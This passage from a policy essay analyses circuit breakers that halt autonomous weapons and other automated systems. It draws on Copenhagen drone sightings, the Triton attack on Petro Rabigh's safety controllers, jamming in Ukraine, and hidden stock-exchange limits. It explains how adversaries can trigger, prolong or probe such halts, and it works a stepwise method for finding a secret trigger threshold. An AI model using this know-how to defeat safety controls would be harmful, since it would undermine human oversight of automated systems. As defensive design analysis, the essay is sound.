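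Later inquiries gave these suspicions little support. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) reports that the Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 reported sightings in 11 countries and found only four with confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova. B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reported that eight of Denmark's twelve police districts had reached a conclusion by June 2026, and none of the eight could establish that illegal drones had flown. The Copenhagen police closed their investigation after nine months without a suspect, according to Jeppesen and Rasmussen's *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). The Danish armed forces, however, concluded that drones had flown over military sites several times that September. It is still unknown whether the airport closure was due to an attack,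 a prank or a false alarm.

Danish air traffic controllers reported 107 illegal drone flights near airports in 2025, about a sixth more than in 2024. Yet Paternoster and Schumann's count of disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different countries. The drones may have become more intrusive, or airports may have become quicker to close and slower to reopen after about 23 drones entered Polish airspace on 9 September 2025. If airports have become more cautious, a sighting like the one that stopped flights at Copenhagen for only ten minutes in December 2024 could now stop them for hours.

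### The Petro Rabigh shutdowns

Petro Rabigh refines oil and makes chemicals on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. A serious fault there could release poisonous gas or cause an explosion, so separate safety controllers monitor the plant. E&E News explains that if enough of these controllers detect danger, they stop the process without waiting for human approval.

In June 2017 a controller shut down part of the plant, although everything seemed to be working normally. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, took the controller away for tests and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August two emergency systems shut down part of the plant again, though engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong. This time investigators found malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers. The plant was down for more than a week.

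The hackers apparently wanted to do worse than halt the refinery. According to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while the plant appeared to run normally. They could then have damaged the plant or injured people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the controllers twice shut the refinery down. TechTarget reports that researchers at FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, reasoned that the hackers could have forced a shutdown much more easily if that was all they wanted.

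In this case the safety rule worked as intended. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes the August halt as a safe shutdown that began when a check on the controllers' code failed. The halt led investigators to an intrusion that the hackers had meant to keep hidden. There seems to be no public figure for what the halt cost the plant, but earlier stops there give a rough idea. *Saudi Arabia’s Petro Rabigh forced to shut ops at petchem complex* (Suratman, 2014) reports that a fault in an air supply unit cut the company's quarterly income by about $8 million. A power cut that damaged furnaces cost about $67 million, according to MEES.

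The indictment charges Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, but its claims remain allegations. FireEye had earlier linked the attack to the same institute with "high confidence", but acknowledged having no specific evidence that the institute built Triton. Investigators also found signs that a group linked to Iran had probed the plant's networks.

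### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

A remotely piloted drone needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its pilot. It may hover, land or turn back so that it doesn't fly on and crash. This works well when contact fails by accident, but in Ukraine both armies jam the link on purpose, and drones often come down before they reach their targets, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025). Electronic Warfare Hub (2025), a specialist website, singles out returning home and waiting in the air as rules that fail in jammed areas. A drone that waits is halted until the link comes back or the battery runs out, so even a short halt can lead to the loss of the drone.

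An army that jams drones wants to stop the attack, and it matters little to that army whether a drone turns back or crashes. Some halts are unintended, however, because drones also fly into interference from their own side. A force under attack will naturally jam if that makes the attackers stop, but the attackers can still defend themselves if the halt leaves their self-defence functions running.

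Jamming can be expensive. Euromaidan Press (2026) puts the price of one Russian jammer at $1.5 million and notes that large jammers are targets for the drones they are meant to defeat. If a Ukrainian drone is worth $1,000, the jammer has to bring down 1,500 of them to cost Ukraine as much as it cost Russia. The jammer may still be worth buying if it saves a few tanks.

### Cheap signals and costly stops

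Outsiders could set off the safety rules of the cars, airports and drones because these systems have to respond to the world around them. A driverless car must detect objects on the road, an airport must take reports of drones seriously, and a drone must detect a lost link. Reaching the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh was far harder and took skilled hackers several months. A circuit breaker that counts shots has to monitor the enemy, so it is exposed to outsiders more like the airport than the plant.

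The Copenhagen closure suggests how much cheaper a signal can be than the stop it causes. If there were three drones, each affected nearly 7,000 passengers. No total cost for the closure seems to have been published. But if each drone cost €10,000, a generous estimate, and the owner lost all three, the closure cost more than the drones once the average passenger's lost time and extra expenses exceeded €1.50. At €50 a passenger, the closure cost €1 million, or 33 times as much as the drones. If there were no drones, a few mistaken reports caused the same losses at no cost.

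Restarting is slow partly because showing that a danger has gone is harder than reporting one. One person can report a drone in a few seconds, but the airport has to search the nearby sky before reopening. An opponent can also repeat the signal just as the search ends.

The cases differ most in how much a single signal can stop. A cone stops one car, so the protesters had to chase the fleet around the city. A sighting can close a whole airport, and a jammer can affect every drone within range that depends on the same link. If one count stops Blue's entire fleet, Red needs to manipulate it only once. Giving every group of ten drones its own breaker would force Red to bait each group separately, but fighting could then spread to the drones still running, which is the usual drawback of a partial halt.

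### How operators respond

Waymo said it would report interference with its cars to the police. Punishment can deter local protesters, who risk arrest every time they go out, but it does little against an opponent nobody can identify. After the Copenhagen police closed their case, the Danish justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, said it was in the nature of hybrid warfare that the adversary does not reveal itself. Blue would find it equally hard to punish Red for using unmarked motorboats.

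Operators can also require stronger evidence before they stop. Wiebe de Jager, a Dutch drone expert quoted in The Star's *Explainer-Drone incursions* (2025), warned that many drone scares turn out to be false alarms. The same article reports that airports were mostly relying on detection tools, while the German government had proposed letting police shoot drones down. McNabb (2026) concluded in *Danish Investigation Finds No Proof Drones Caused Copenhagen Airport Shutdown* that airports need to know better what is in their airspace. This is difficult because standard radar is not set up to detect many small drones, according to David Bacci, an Oxford researcher quoted by Paternoster and Schumann.

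Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms, but it also increases the chance of missing a real danger. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm one night in ten and detects 90 percent of real drones. If the airport closes only when both sensors agree, it closes by mistake one night in a hundred, but it misses 19 percent of real drones instead of 10 percent. These figures hold only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. Petro Rabigh's safety controllers also had to agree before they stopped the plant, but the malware had infected at least six of them. An enemy who can deceive one of Blue's sensors can probably deceive a second sensor of the same design.

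Hiding the level that triggers a halt may help too, until opponents work it out from earlier halts.

Ukrainian drone makers have instead begun to remove the halt. UNITED24 Media describes a system from the manufacturer Vyriy that keeps a drone flying on a set course at the same speed and height when the link fails, until the pilot regains control. Euromaidan Press reported that by June 2026 a growing share of Ukraine's strike drones carried AI that could lock onto a target without a live link. Jamming the link to such a drone no longer stops its attack.

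### Do induced halts make militaries give up halts?

Events in Ukraine suggest that they do, at least when the halts are frequent. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) concluded that AI had not yet transformed the drone war, although both sides were developing AI drones partly to get around jamming. By December, according to TechCentral.ie, Ukrainian pilots increasingly relied on AI to guide drones that had lost their link. The reports from 2026 also suggest this shift but don't give the share of drones involved. Jamming is only one reason for the change, since both armies also want faster decisions and fewer operators.

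The change is also fairly narrow. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had made significant progress with partial autonomy, but human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. With Vyriy's system, the pilot can steer again as soon as the link returns. A drone can keep flying through jamming and still have limits on where it goes and what it may attack.

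Civilian operators have mostly kept the safety rules that make them stop. After the disruption at Copenhagen, European airports kept closing for suspected drones through October and November 2025. At Petro Rabigh, the owners called in outside investigators and cleaned the infected systems, and there is no sign that they considered running the plant without safety controllers.

A small calculation suggests why owners might react so differently. Suppose a flash war would do Blue 1,000 units of harm, and the circuit breaker removes a 1 percent chance of one each year. The breaker then prevents 10 units of harm a year on average. If each halt does Blue 2 units of harm, Blue is better off without the breaker once it suffers more than five halts a year. By exploiting the halts too often, Red could lead Blue to scrap the breaker, which Red may never have wanted, since a flash war would hurt Red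 too.

Now suppose a flash war would also cause losses of 3,000 in other countries. The breaker is then worth 40 a year to all countries combined, enough to justify up to twenty halts, but Blue still has no reason of its own to accept more than five. A chemical company would suffer heavily from an explosion at its own plant, so it has a strong reason to accept unnecessary shutdowns. An army whose drone loses its link gives up the attack if the drone stops, but the danger of letting it fly on may fall on bystanders.

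No military is publicly known to have adopted an automatic escalation breaker and then dropped it under pressure of this kind. The drones in Ukraine are losing a different rule, which responds to a lost radio link rather than to the intensity of the fighting. The Geneva conference wanted states to be able to stop their autonomous weapons where feasible, but a drone that keeps flying while jammed can't receive an order to stop. That makes a mutual halt harder, because neither side could reliably call off all its drones.

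A circuit breaker on board each drone can't count the whole fleet's shots if the drone is cut off from the others. Suppose Blue has 400 drones and wants them to stop if together they fire more than 200 weapons in a minute. At 200 weapons, the drones have fired an average of half a weapon each, so no drone can tell from its own firing that the fleet has reached the limit. If each drone stopped after firing more than two weapons in a minute, the fleet could fire 800, four times the limit, without any drone stopping.

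## What a halted force keeps running, and how it restarts

A drone that keeps flying when an enemy jams its link can finish its attack, but nobody can call it back. The designer of a halt for a whole force faces a similar trade-off. The machines can shut down, keep some functions running or carry out their last order, and the choice largely determines what an enemy gains by attacking them. The designer must also decide what must happen before the machines may attack again, because an enemy who controls the restart can choose when they fight.

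### Four defaults

Suppose Blue's circuit breaker has just tripped. Blue could have set its drones to do any of four things next.

| What keeps running | What it leaves open to attack | The mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole force | Losing the force to an attack nobody saw |
| Sensing | The whole force, though officers can watch | Seeing an attack too late to restart |
| Sensing and self-defence | Whatever lies outside the force's own defences | Shooting at friendly or harmless craft |
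| The last order | Nothing new | Carrying out an order that no longer makes sense |

Shutting everything down makes the most sense when the machines themselves are faulty. If a bad software update makes Blue's drones mistake fishing boats for missile boats, their self-defence is no more reliable than their attacks. But drones in the air still need motors and navigation, so only those that have landed can shut down completely.

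If Blue keeps its sensors running, its officers can at least see an attack coming. In the earlier example, they needed 115 seconds to notice, decide and restart, which was quick enough against drones 10 kilometres away but far too slow against missiles. Radars also reveal their positions whenever they transmit.

Adding self-defence protects the halted force, but not necessarily the port or the troops it was there to defend. It also risks another mistake like the one that led to the loss of the Tornado.

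Drones that carry out their last order when they lose contact give the enemy no new opening. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, considers this the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a drone that cannot act without its operator "goes inert" when the link fails. The group also warns that unintended attacks and escalation are most likely when nobody can recall the weapon. If Blue sends drones to sink a landing ship and the ship surrenders ten minutes later, drones that are out of contact will still sink it. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026), a technical paper on autonomous agents, calls this acting under "stale authority" and proposes that software check its permission again at the moment it acts. Following the last order doesn't help in a flash war, because that order is usually to keep fighting.

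Engineers would call a force that shuts down completely "fail-safe" and one that keeps its defences running "fail-operational". Automatic landing in fog shows how the better choice can change within seconds. Some airliners have three autopilots that fly the approach and compare their results. If one fails while the aircraft is high, the crew can abandon the landing and climb away. Below a set height, often 100 or 200 feet, the crew has little time to take over, so the two remaining autopilots outvote the faulty one and finish the landing. The Airbus A320 has only two autopilots, but each monitors itself, so a faulty one disconnects and the other finishes the landing.

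Blue's drones are in a similar position. Those far from Red can safely shut down, while those within range of its missiles need to keep working. But nobody is trying to make two autopilots fail together, whereas Red would attack all of Blue's sensors at once.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, deals with single engagements rather than pauses of a whole force. Its current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete an engagement within time, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) noted in an annotated copy that the 2012 version limited only the time.

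An operator can give further input only if the link works, so if an enemy jams it, the weapon must stop once it reaches its limits. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons, although Scharre expects people to have the least time to react in cyberspace.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A defensive system can skip this review if operators supervise it and it defends bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by targeting objects rather than people.

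The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In the week of the deadline, in early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* described the update as still to come, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

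The memorandum also orders the government to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade the AI systems U.S. forces depend on. A circuit breaker that Red can set off would give Red that ability. The Pentagon would therefore find it hard to adopt one unless essential functions kept running during the halt.

Congress may add its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require ways to intervene in or stop an autonomous weapon's operation, and "fail-safe mechanisms" that let people take manual control. To engineers, "fail-safe" means that a system enters a safe state when something fails, and a drone waiting for manual control over a jammed link is not in a safe state. The committee largely followed a bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), which would require that operators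 can deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The House draft would leave more to the Pentagon.

In a letter released by his office, Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon has assessed efforts by adversaries to deliberately cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He was worried about losing bases and overflight rights abroad, but an enemy could stage the same kind of incident to halt a fleet.

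### Oktenli's recovery rule

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, examined restarts in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His main example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The munition loses its datalink, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys obscure its view, so its software rightly withdraws permission to attack. Then a good position reading arrives, or the link briefly returns. If a single good reading restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by jamming it and then letting it recover.

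Oktenli proposes that weapons lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. Before a weapon enters service, its designers would list the evidence it needs for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking. An attack might require healthy sensors, a confirmed target, a recent position fix and no protected site nearby. Lawyers would review the list before anyone used the weapon.

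When required evidence fails, the weapon immediately loses every permission that depends on it. A permission returns only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these. One clean image should not cancel thirty seconds of corrupted ones. Oktenli sets no universal waiting time, because a short-range defence under mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

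The restored permission to fire lapses if the sensor image, target track, navigation data, software version or rules change before the weapon fires. This rule might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, whose control stations apparently kept their permission to fire while the launchers were on standby. Taken literally, though, it would stop a weapon from ever firing, because a camera produces a new image many times a second, so designers would have to decide how much change should cancel the permission.

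Testers would then attack the recovery step by jamming and deceiving the weapon while plotting its permissions over time. They would check whether any permissions return too early, whether pulses of interference make the weapon switch back and forth, and whether old evidence survives a software update. The Pentagon's testing manual already calls for trials under electronic attack, but according to Oktenli it does not explicitly make permissions over time a standard measurement. In an earlier article, Oktenli asked for controls that testers can exercise on a range and reviewers can read in an after-action review.

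The proposal gives no numbers and reports no trials. Oktenli wrote it for weapons whose evidence has degraded, not for a halt that begins because the fighting is too intense. The method still applies fairly well to a circuit breaker, which also needs a rule for when its evidence is good enough to restart.

### Switching back and forth

Engineers call rapid switching around a threshold "flapping" or "chattering". They often prevent it with hysteresis, which here means switching off at one threshold and on again only at a higher one.

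Suppose Blue's drones score the quality of their evidence from 0 to 100 every ten seconds. With one threshold, they may attack whenever the score is at least 70. With two, they lose permission below 70 and regain it at 80 or above. The last column adds a waiting time, so the score must stay there for twenty seconds before they regain permission.

| Seconds | Score | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and a wait |
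|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | On | On | On |
| 10 | 66 | Off | Off | Off |
| 20 | 73 | On | Off | Off |
| 30 | 68 | Off | Off | Off |
| 40 | 81 | On | On | Off |
| 50 | 69 | Off | Off | Off |
| 60 | 76 | On | Off | Off |
| 70 | 82 | On | On | Off |
| 80 | 85 | On | On | Off |
| 90 | 84 | On | On | On |

With one threshold, the permission changes six times in a minute. Two thresholds reduce this to four changes, but the stray value of 81 at 40 seconds still lets the drones attack. The waiting time prevents that and leaves only two changes. But the drones then go without permission for 80 seconds instead of 30, and a Red drone can fly about 2 kilometres in the extra 50 seconds.

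The waiting time has a basis in control theory. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), drawing on work by Hespanha and Morse, explains that switching too fast between modes can make a system unstable, even if each mode is stable on its own. The system remains stable if it spends enough time in each mode on average.

But a waiting time also lets Red prolong the halt with little jamming. Suppose the drones take a reading every second and any bad reading restarts the twenty-second wait. Red then needs to jam for only one second in every twenty. With one threshold and no wait, Red would have to jam continuously. Oktenli observes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate, and uses this to argue against quick recovery, but it is a problem for slow recovery too. Blue could ignore isolated bad readings when it times the wait, which would at least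 force Red to jam more often.

Separate thresholds for halting and restarting don't help if the halt itself lowers the number Blue measures. Blue's breaker counts the shots fired by Blue's own drones. If they fire 240 weapons in a minute and then halt, the count soon falls to zero, below any restart threshold, even if the battle is still fierce. If they all restart together, the count returns to 240 and they halt again. Blue could instead restart a quarter of them at a time. The count would rise to 60, then 120, then 180, and the officers would know to hold back the last quarter because it would bring the count back to 240.

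Power engineers face a similar problem when many appliances switch on and off to steady a grid. *Decentralized Approach to Detect and Eliminate Flapping Phenomena due to Flexible Resources* (2025) describes a scheme in which each unit becomes less likely to switch once it detects a sustained oscillation. Central control also stopped the oscillation, but it limited the units' useful response, especially at the start of a disturbance. A fleet that restarts too cautiously could fail to help when its own side needs it most.

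### If the enemy never stops jamming

An enemy who knows that jamming takes away a weapon's permissions has a reason to jam constantly to avoid attack. Oktenli raises this objection and replies that enemies already attack communications, navigation and sensors. Letting the weapon keep its full permissions would not defeat the jamming, and would let it fire without good evidence of what it was firing at.

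Designers should therefore decide before a mission what the weapon may still do under jamming. It might navigate, keep track of a target, relay data or return to a set area. Oktenli would also let it attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but would require fresh confirmation from outside for other kinds.

Limiting jammed drones to tracking works well against the danger of mistaken attacks, but less well against the problem of sanctuary. If Red jams the strait while its landing ships cross, a Blue drone that only tracks the ships doesn't stop them. Blue gains much more if its drones are allowed to attack some targets under jamming. A large warship might qualify, because radar, infrared and ordinary cameras can all help identify it, but a small boat that looks like a fishing boat would not. Red would then have a reason to cross in small boats.

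### Stopping attacks but not defences

Several proposals would exempt some functions from a pause. The 2025 circuit breaker would leave surveillance running. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law that gives people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, except in time-critical defence. A missile flying at 600 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in those five seconds, so the exemption makes sense. But the flash war between the patrol drone and the foreign ship grew because the ship's defences fired back at once. If both sides exempt their defences, some of their fastest reactions remain automatic.

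The same machine can also be used for both attack and defence. A small drone carrying a kilogram of explosive can ram another drone or fly into a ship's radar, depending on its orders. If Blue halts 300 of its drones and keeps 100 as interceptors, Red may see 100 drones ready to attack. Blue could allow its interceptors to hit only flying objects near its own ships. Directive 3000.09 similarly bases its exemption on how the military intends to use a system. A limit based on intended use may satisfy Blue's lawyers, but Red cannot see what Blue intends.

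A visible halt may not reassure Red either. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a gesture of restraint is hard to trust if a country planning to attack would also make it and then wait for its chance. The paper contrasts such signals with "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make an attack difficult or impossible. A software lock on circling drones is a weak signal because Blue can remove it unseen. Withdrawing the drones is a stronger one because Red can check their distance by radar. If they withdraw 25 kilometres, they need ten minutes to return at 150 kilometres an hour, whatever their software allows. But the interceptors would then be too far away to protect Blue's ships, unless the ships withdrew too.

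Self-defence can restart the fighting even if both sides mean to keep the halt. Suppose the Blue and Red fleets may each shoot at anything hostile within 5 kilometres of their ships, and the nearest opposing ships are 8 kilometres apart. The two defended zones then overlap by 2 kilometres. A Blue interceptor that chases a stray drone through the overlap is inside Red's zone, so Red may fire at it, and Red's interceptor then enters Blue's zone. Keeping opposing ships at least 10 kilometres apart removes the overlap, but this prevents such an exchange only if interceptors also stay within their own zones.

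Blue must also decide whether defensive shots count towards tripping the circuit breaker. If they do, Red can prolong a halt by sending motorboats for Blue to shoot at. If they don't, two sets of defences could keep firing at each other without tripping it. A separate count of defensive shots could alert the officers without stopping the defences.

### Should an attack end the halt?

If an attack automatically ends the halt, Red has less time to strike a weakened opponent. Under the mutual halt in the earlier calculation, Red gained 50 by striking while Blue kept half its defence running, and faced an expected penalty of 30. If the gain builds up evenly over fifteen minutes, it takes more than nine minutes to exceed the penalty. A rule that restores Blue's full force sooner than that leaves Red with a net loss. The rule helps much less if the first salvo does most of the damage.

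The Hague Regulations of 1907 contain a similar rule for armistices. A serious violation by one side lets the other denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, resume fighting immediately. If private individuals break it on their own initiative, the injured side may demand only compensation or the offenders' punishment. A drone can't tell whether an armed motorboat is acting on Red's orders, so software that ended the halt at the first shot would treat both kinds of violation alike.

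A faked attack would end the halt just as a real one would. Red could provoke a restart with a false missile track, as in the Patriot example, and a third party could do the same to keep the war going. Honest mistakes are dangerous too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and believed the ships were trying to kill them. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, which the crew did not fire.

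How sure Blue should be before it ends a halt depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that restarting after a false alarm costs Blue 100, because the war resumes, and that staying halted through a real attack costs it *L*. Ending the halt is then worthwhile only if the probability of a real attack exceeds

100 / (100 + *L*).

If Blue's self-defence is running, *L* might be 50, and Blue should wait until the probability is above two thirds. If only its sensors are running, *L* might be 200, and one third is enough.

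Now suppose Red attacks during 5 percent of halts. Each of Blue's sensors reports an attack in 90 percent of halts with an attack and 20 percent of halts without one. One report raises the probability of a real attack to 19 percent, two raise it to 52 percent and three to 83 percent. Blue should therefore restart after two reports if it has no self-defence, but can wait for a third if it does.

Like the figures for the airport's sensors, these hold only if the sensors fail independently. Blue should therefore look for confirmation from a different kind of source, such as a camera image or a crew's report of a hit. The crew's report would be hard to fake, but it would come only after the damage.

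Blue could also match its response to the strength of the evidence. One report could let the threatened ship defend itself, and confirmation from a different kind of sensor could end the halt for the ships nearby. Only an officer could end it for the whole fleet. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* argues that states need clear lines of authority and accountability for people who step in when automated data may be wrong. It gives the example of Petrov, who could legally have passed the false warning up the chain of command.

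Red could still block the order to restart by jamming the link to Blue's officer. Blue's ships would keep defending themselves but could not attack until the officer regained contact.

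## Hidden and random triggers: the Frankfurt and Madrid stock exchanges

An enemy who knows exactly what triggers a halt can cause one, stay just below the limit, or rush to act before the halt begins. One possible defence is to keep the trigger secret, as Frankfurt's stock exchange does with the price limits that interrupt its trading. Madrid's exchange publishes its limits. A 2017 study found no sign that secrecy made the interruptions work better or worse, but it did not look for people who set them off on purpose. In the strait, a secret trigger would make it harder for Red to stay below the limit, but not much harder to cause a halt.

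### Comparing the two exchanges

Both exchanges use volatility interruptions, which replace normal trading in a single share with a short auction. During the auction, investors can enter, change or cancel orders and see the price at which the shares would trade if the auction ended at that moment. An interruption starts if the price moves too far from the last auction price (the static limit) or from the previous trade (the dynamic limit).

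Clapham, Gomber and colleagues (2017), in *Managing Excess Volatility*, studied the shares in each exchange's main index from January 2011 to September 2015. They excluded interruptions that came too close to a scheduled auction or to each other, then compared the fifteen minutes before and after each of the remaining 3,271.

| | Frankfurt (Xetra system) | Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Price limits | Secret | Published |
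| Usual static limit | About 3%, by the researchers' estimate | 4–10% |
| Minimum length | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Random extra time | Up to 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |
| Interruptions studied | 2,337 | 934 |
| Change in price variation | −23% | −20% |
| Change in orders close to the current price | −10% | −19% |

Prices varied less after an interruption, but there were fewer orders near the current price, so a large trade would have moved the price more. The researchers used regressions to separate the effects of disclosure, the length of the interruption and the width of the limits from market conditions such as trading volume. Disclosure had no statistically significant effect on price variation or the supply of orders, whether they compared the fifteen minutes before and after an interruption or only the five minutes.

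Clapham and colleagues suggest that secrecy made no difference because professional traders can work out the hidden limits from trade data. They estimated the static limits themselves by taking the largest move from the last auction price in the fifteen minutes before each interruption. In Madrid, where they knew the actual limits, more than 81 percent of the estimates were within a quarter of a percentage point of the true figure. In Frankfurt, 65 percent of the estimates fell between 2.9 and 3.0 percent, so the secret limit was probably 3 percent most of the time.

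The result on disclosure is weaker than it looks. With only two exchanges, the variable for disclosure also marks whether a share trades in Madrid. Clapham and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they controlled for all the other differences they could observe. But they also controlled for each individual share. Every share in the sample belongs to only one exchange, so these controls absorb any constant difference between Frankfurt and Madrid, including the effect of disclosure. The same problem affects their conclusion that shorter interruptions work better, which seems to rest mainly on differences of a few seconds caused by random endings, rather than on a comparison of two-minute and five-minute interruptions.

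Exchanges that hide their limits say they do so to stop people from manipulating prices or deliberately triggering interruptions. The study doesn't test whether secrecy works, because it measures what happened after interruptions, not why they began. It found that the number of trades rose sharply just before interruptions on both exchanges, so secrecy did not prevent a last-minute burst of trading. But that burst may have been what pushed the price to the limit.

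### The exchanges' present rules

The two exchanges still differ in the same way. Under Sociedad de Bolsas' *Circular 1/2026 Operating rules of the Spanish Stock Exchange Interconnection* (2026), the auction still lasts five minutes and then ends at a random moment within the next 30 seconds, and the exchange will publish the static and dynamic limits for each share. In Frankfurt, according to Eurex's *Volatility Interruption during Continuous Trading*, an interruption usually ends at random after a minimum time. If the new price would still be far from the old one, the interruption continues until staff end it. Eurex, which belongs to the same group as the Frankfurt exchange, gives neither the limits nor the minimum time.

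European Union law allows both approaches. Exchanges must report the settings of their circuit breakers to national regulators, but need only tell the public what leads to a halt and the principles behind the settings. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, proposed that exchanges also publish information at least once a year on when their breakers had tripped. Some of those it consulted warned that too much detail could help manipulators, and in April 2025 ESMA dropped the idea and asked for exchanges to give the information to regulators instead.

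### Fixed rules or an official's judgement

A halt is also hard to predict if an official decides when to call it. Subrahmanyam argued for such discretion in 1995 and again in *Stock market circuit breakers* (2012), a review for the British government. A fixed rule responds only to the size of a price move, whereas an official can ask what caused it and let trading continue if a company really has lost value. Discretion also adds a random element, which weakens the magnet effect. But investors may lose trust in a market if they think officials halt it arbitrarily. The economist Lester Telser argued in 1981 that fixed rules were better because people could predict them.

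Spain's regulator could once suspend trading in a share at its own discretion, while fixed limits applied to daily price moves, so the two can be compared. Kim, Yagüe and Yang (2003), in *Trading Halts or Price Limits*, found that volatility rose after prices hit the limits. After the regulator's halts, volatility stayed the same and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. But the halted companies were larger and more actively traded, and investors usually learned the reason for a halt, so the explanation may have calmed them more than the discretion did. However, the paper also describes a 1990 laboratory experiment in which prices adjusted to news better under fixed limits.

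The worry about arbitrary halts has some basis. *Why can't I trade?*, by Zechman, Nathan Marshall and Jonathan Rogers, examined halts on American exchanges from 2012 to 2015. It found signs that the halts reflected the preferences of the exchanges' constituents as well as the exchanges' stated aims.

In the strait, an officer with discretion could look at sixty empty motorboats and decide not to halt, but a flash war may be over before the officer decides. A mutual halt also lacks a neutral official to call it. If Blue's officers could stop both fleets, Red would suspect them of doing so whenever Blue was losing.

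A halting rule can also be random without giving officials any discretion. *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies* (Subrahmanyam, 1997) models investors with private information who trade less to avoid triggering a halt. This raises costs for the small investors the halt was supposed to protect. Randomising the rule reduces the problem because it makes the halt harder for informed investors to predict.

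The military equivalent is a commander who fires less to stay below the limit. That may be good, since the circuit breaker is meant to reduce firing. It is bad if Red is spreading out an attack so that the breaker never trips. A random trigger makes such an attack harder to plan, but it also removes the sharp limit that might have led a cautious commander to hold fire.

### How to find a hidden trigger

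Suppose Blue sets its circuit breaker's limit at 235 weapons a minute and keeps it secret. Red knows only that the limit is between 100 and 420. Red sends out unarmed motorboats, varies how much fire they draw, and watches whether Blue's drones stop.

| Probe | Weapons Blue fires in a minute | Result | Red now knows the limit is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | Halt | 100 and 260 |
| 2 | 180 | No halt | 180 and 260 |
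| 3 | 220 | No halt | 220 and 260 |
| 4 | 240 | Halt | 220 and 240 |
| 5 | 230 | No halt | 230 and 240 |

Each probe halves the range, so after *n* probes its width is

320 / 2ⁿ.

After five probes the range is 10, 1/32 of its original size. If each boat draws four weapons, the five probes take about 280 boats. Red may not need to probe at all. Clapham and colleagues estimated Frankfurt's limits from interruptions that had already happened, and Red could learn the same way from Blue's exercises or accidental halts. Red might also capture a drone and read the limit from its software.

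Red can also cause a halt without knowing the limit. A fleet of 106 boats would draw 424 weapons, which is more than the highest possible limit. If Red knew that the limit was 235, it would need 59 boats, so secrecy less than doubles the number needed to cause a halt. Secrecy is more effective against an aggressor who wants to avoid a halt. Until Red has probed for the limit, it must keep Blue's fire below 100 weapons a minute to be safe, although it could let that fire reach 235 if it knew the limit.

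Halving the range works only if the limit stays the same. Suppose Blue's software picks a new limit every day, with every number between 100 and 420 equally likely. Red then learns nothing about today's limit from yesterday's probes or from a drone captured last week. But Red can still learn the average, which is 260. If it can count Blue's fire at each halt, and its own probing doesn't distort the record, its estimate after 25 halts will typically be off by about 18. It can then work out that 65 boats will cause a halt about half the time and 97 boats about 90 percent of the time.

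This uncertainty also causes problems for Blue. On some days the limit will be so low that a minor skirmish stops the whole force, and on others a flash war could reach 400 weapons a minute before triggering a pause. Blue can narrow the range to avoid these extremes, but that makes the limit easier to guess.

### Triggers based on sudden change

Changing what the trigger measures can also weaken the rush before a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* models investors who estimate how likely a halt is and whose trading on that estimate affects the price. In the model, less extra volatility builds up before the halt when the trigger is a level of volatility instead of a price. The paper presents this as a first step towards better breakers.

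A military version could measure how much the rate of fire varies, rather than how high it is. Suppose Blue and Red count the weapons they fired in each of the last five minutes, and halt if the standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of those five counts exceeds 100.

| Pattern | Weapons fired in each minute | Standard deviation | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady heavy fighting | 480, 490, 500, 490, 480 | 7 | No |
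| Flash war | 20, 20, 30, 120, 400 | 146 | Yes |
| Gradual escalation | 420, 440, 460, 480, 500 | 28 | No |

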